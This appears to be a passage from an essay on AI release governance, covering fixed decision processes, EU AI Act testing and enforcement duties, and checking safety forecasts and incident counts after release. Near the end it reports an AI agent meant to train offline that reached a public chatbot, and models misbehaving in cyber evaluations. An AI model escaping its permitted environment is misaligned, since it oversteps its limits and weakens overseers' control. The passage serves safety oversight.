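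A good decision doesn't show that the process behind it is reliable. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thinks the process was breaking down and would not reliably lead to the right decision about a later model. This is a fair worry about any decision that relies on judgement, because the quality of a judgement depends on who makes it and how much pressure they face.

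It seems best to fix in advance who decides, what evidence they must see, what safeguards each level requires and what happens if the evidence is unclear. A good rule for unclear evidence is to treat a model as having reached a level unless the laboratory can rule that out, because this makes caution the default. People can then use judgement to decide whether a particular model has reached a level, provided they write down their reasons. They should be freer to add restrictions than to remove them, because the laboratory's interests already favour release.

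### Evaluations in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to test the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below this threshold, partly on the basis of benchmark results. Since August 2025, developers of models in this category have had to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

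The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents. If those are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. To do this, it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

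The Act sets no capability level above which a developer must hold a model back. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, developers define their own risk levels and state which they would accept. Developers must therefore test their models but can set much of the threshold themselves, subject to the Commission's view of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer that relied on a saturated benchmark would probably struggle to call its methods state of the art. The enforcement powers are only two months old, so it is too early to say how strictly the Commission will use them.

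### Checking the forecast after release

Every release decision includes a forecast, which people can check later if they write it down specifically enough to be proved wrong. From its pilot, the insurance company predicted a saving of 2.3 minutes per reply, so it can time a random sample of replies in June. For a laboratory, "the model is safe" is too vague to check. OpenAI's card is more specific, reporting that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

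Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had 40 such flags per million real tasks. The simulation then predicts 20 for Astra. If Astra's first million tasks produce 30, the forecast was probably too optimistic, because a true rate of 20 would produce 30 or more flags only about 2% of the time. Before concluding that the simulation was wrong, the laboratory should check that reviewers used the same standard for both models and that users didn't give Astra riskier work.

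Comparing two separate sources of incident reports gives a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose monitoring finds 30 incidents, users report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. Users reported a third of the incidents that monitoring found. If they also reported a third of all incidents, there were 20 × 3 = 60 in total. The two lists together contain 40, so about 20 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists and minor ones on neither.

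Incidents can also correct a laboratory's general view of its models. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved during cyber evaluations. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only after about two and a half hours. A laboratory that promises to contain such behaviour quickly should record both how long the alert took and how long the run took to stop, because an alert alone does not contain the behaviour.

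A year without incidents after release doesn't show that a rule-out evaluation was correct, because the safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried to misuse the model. The laboratory can learn more by keeping old models and retesting them later with better tools and prompts. If ten models are found to have had a capability and the original test detected it in six, the test's detection rate was about 60%. With only ten models, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%, but even a rough estimate is better than assuming that the test would have detected the capability in every model that had it.
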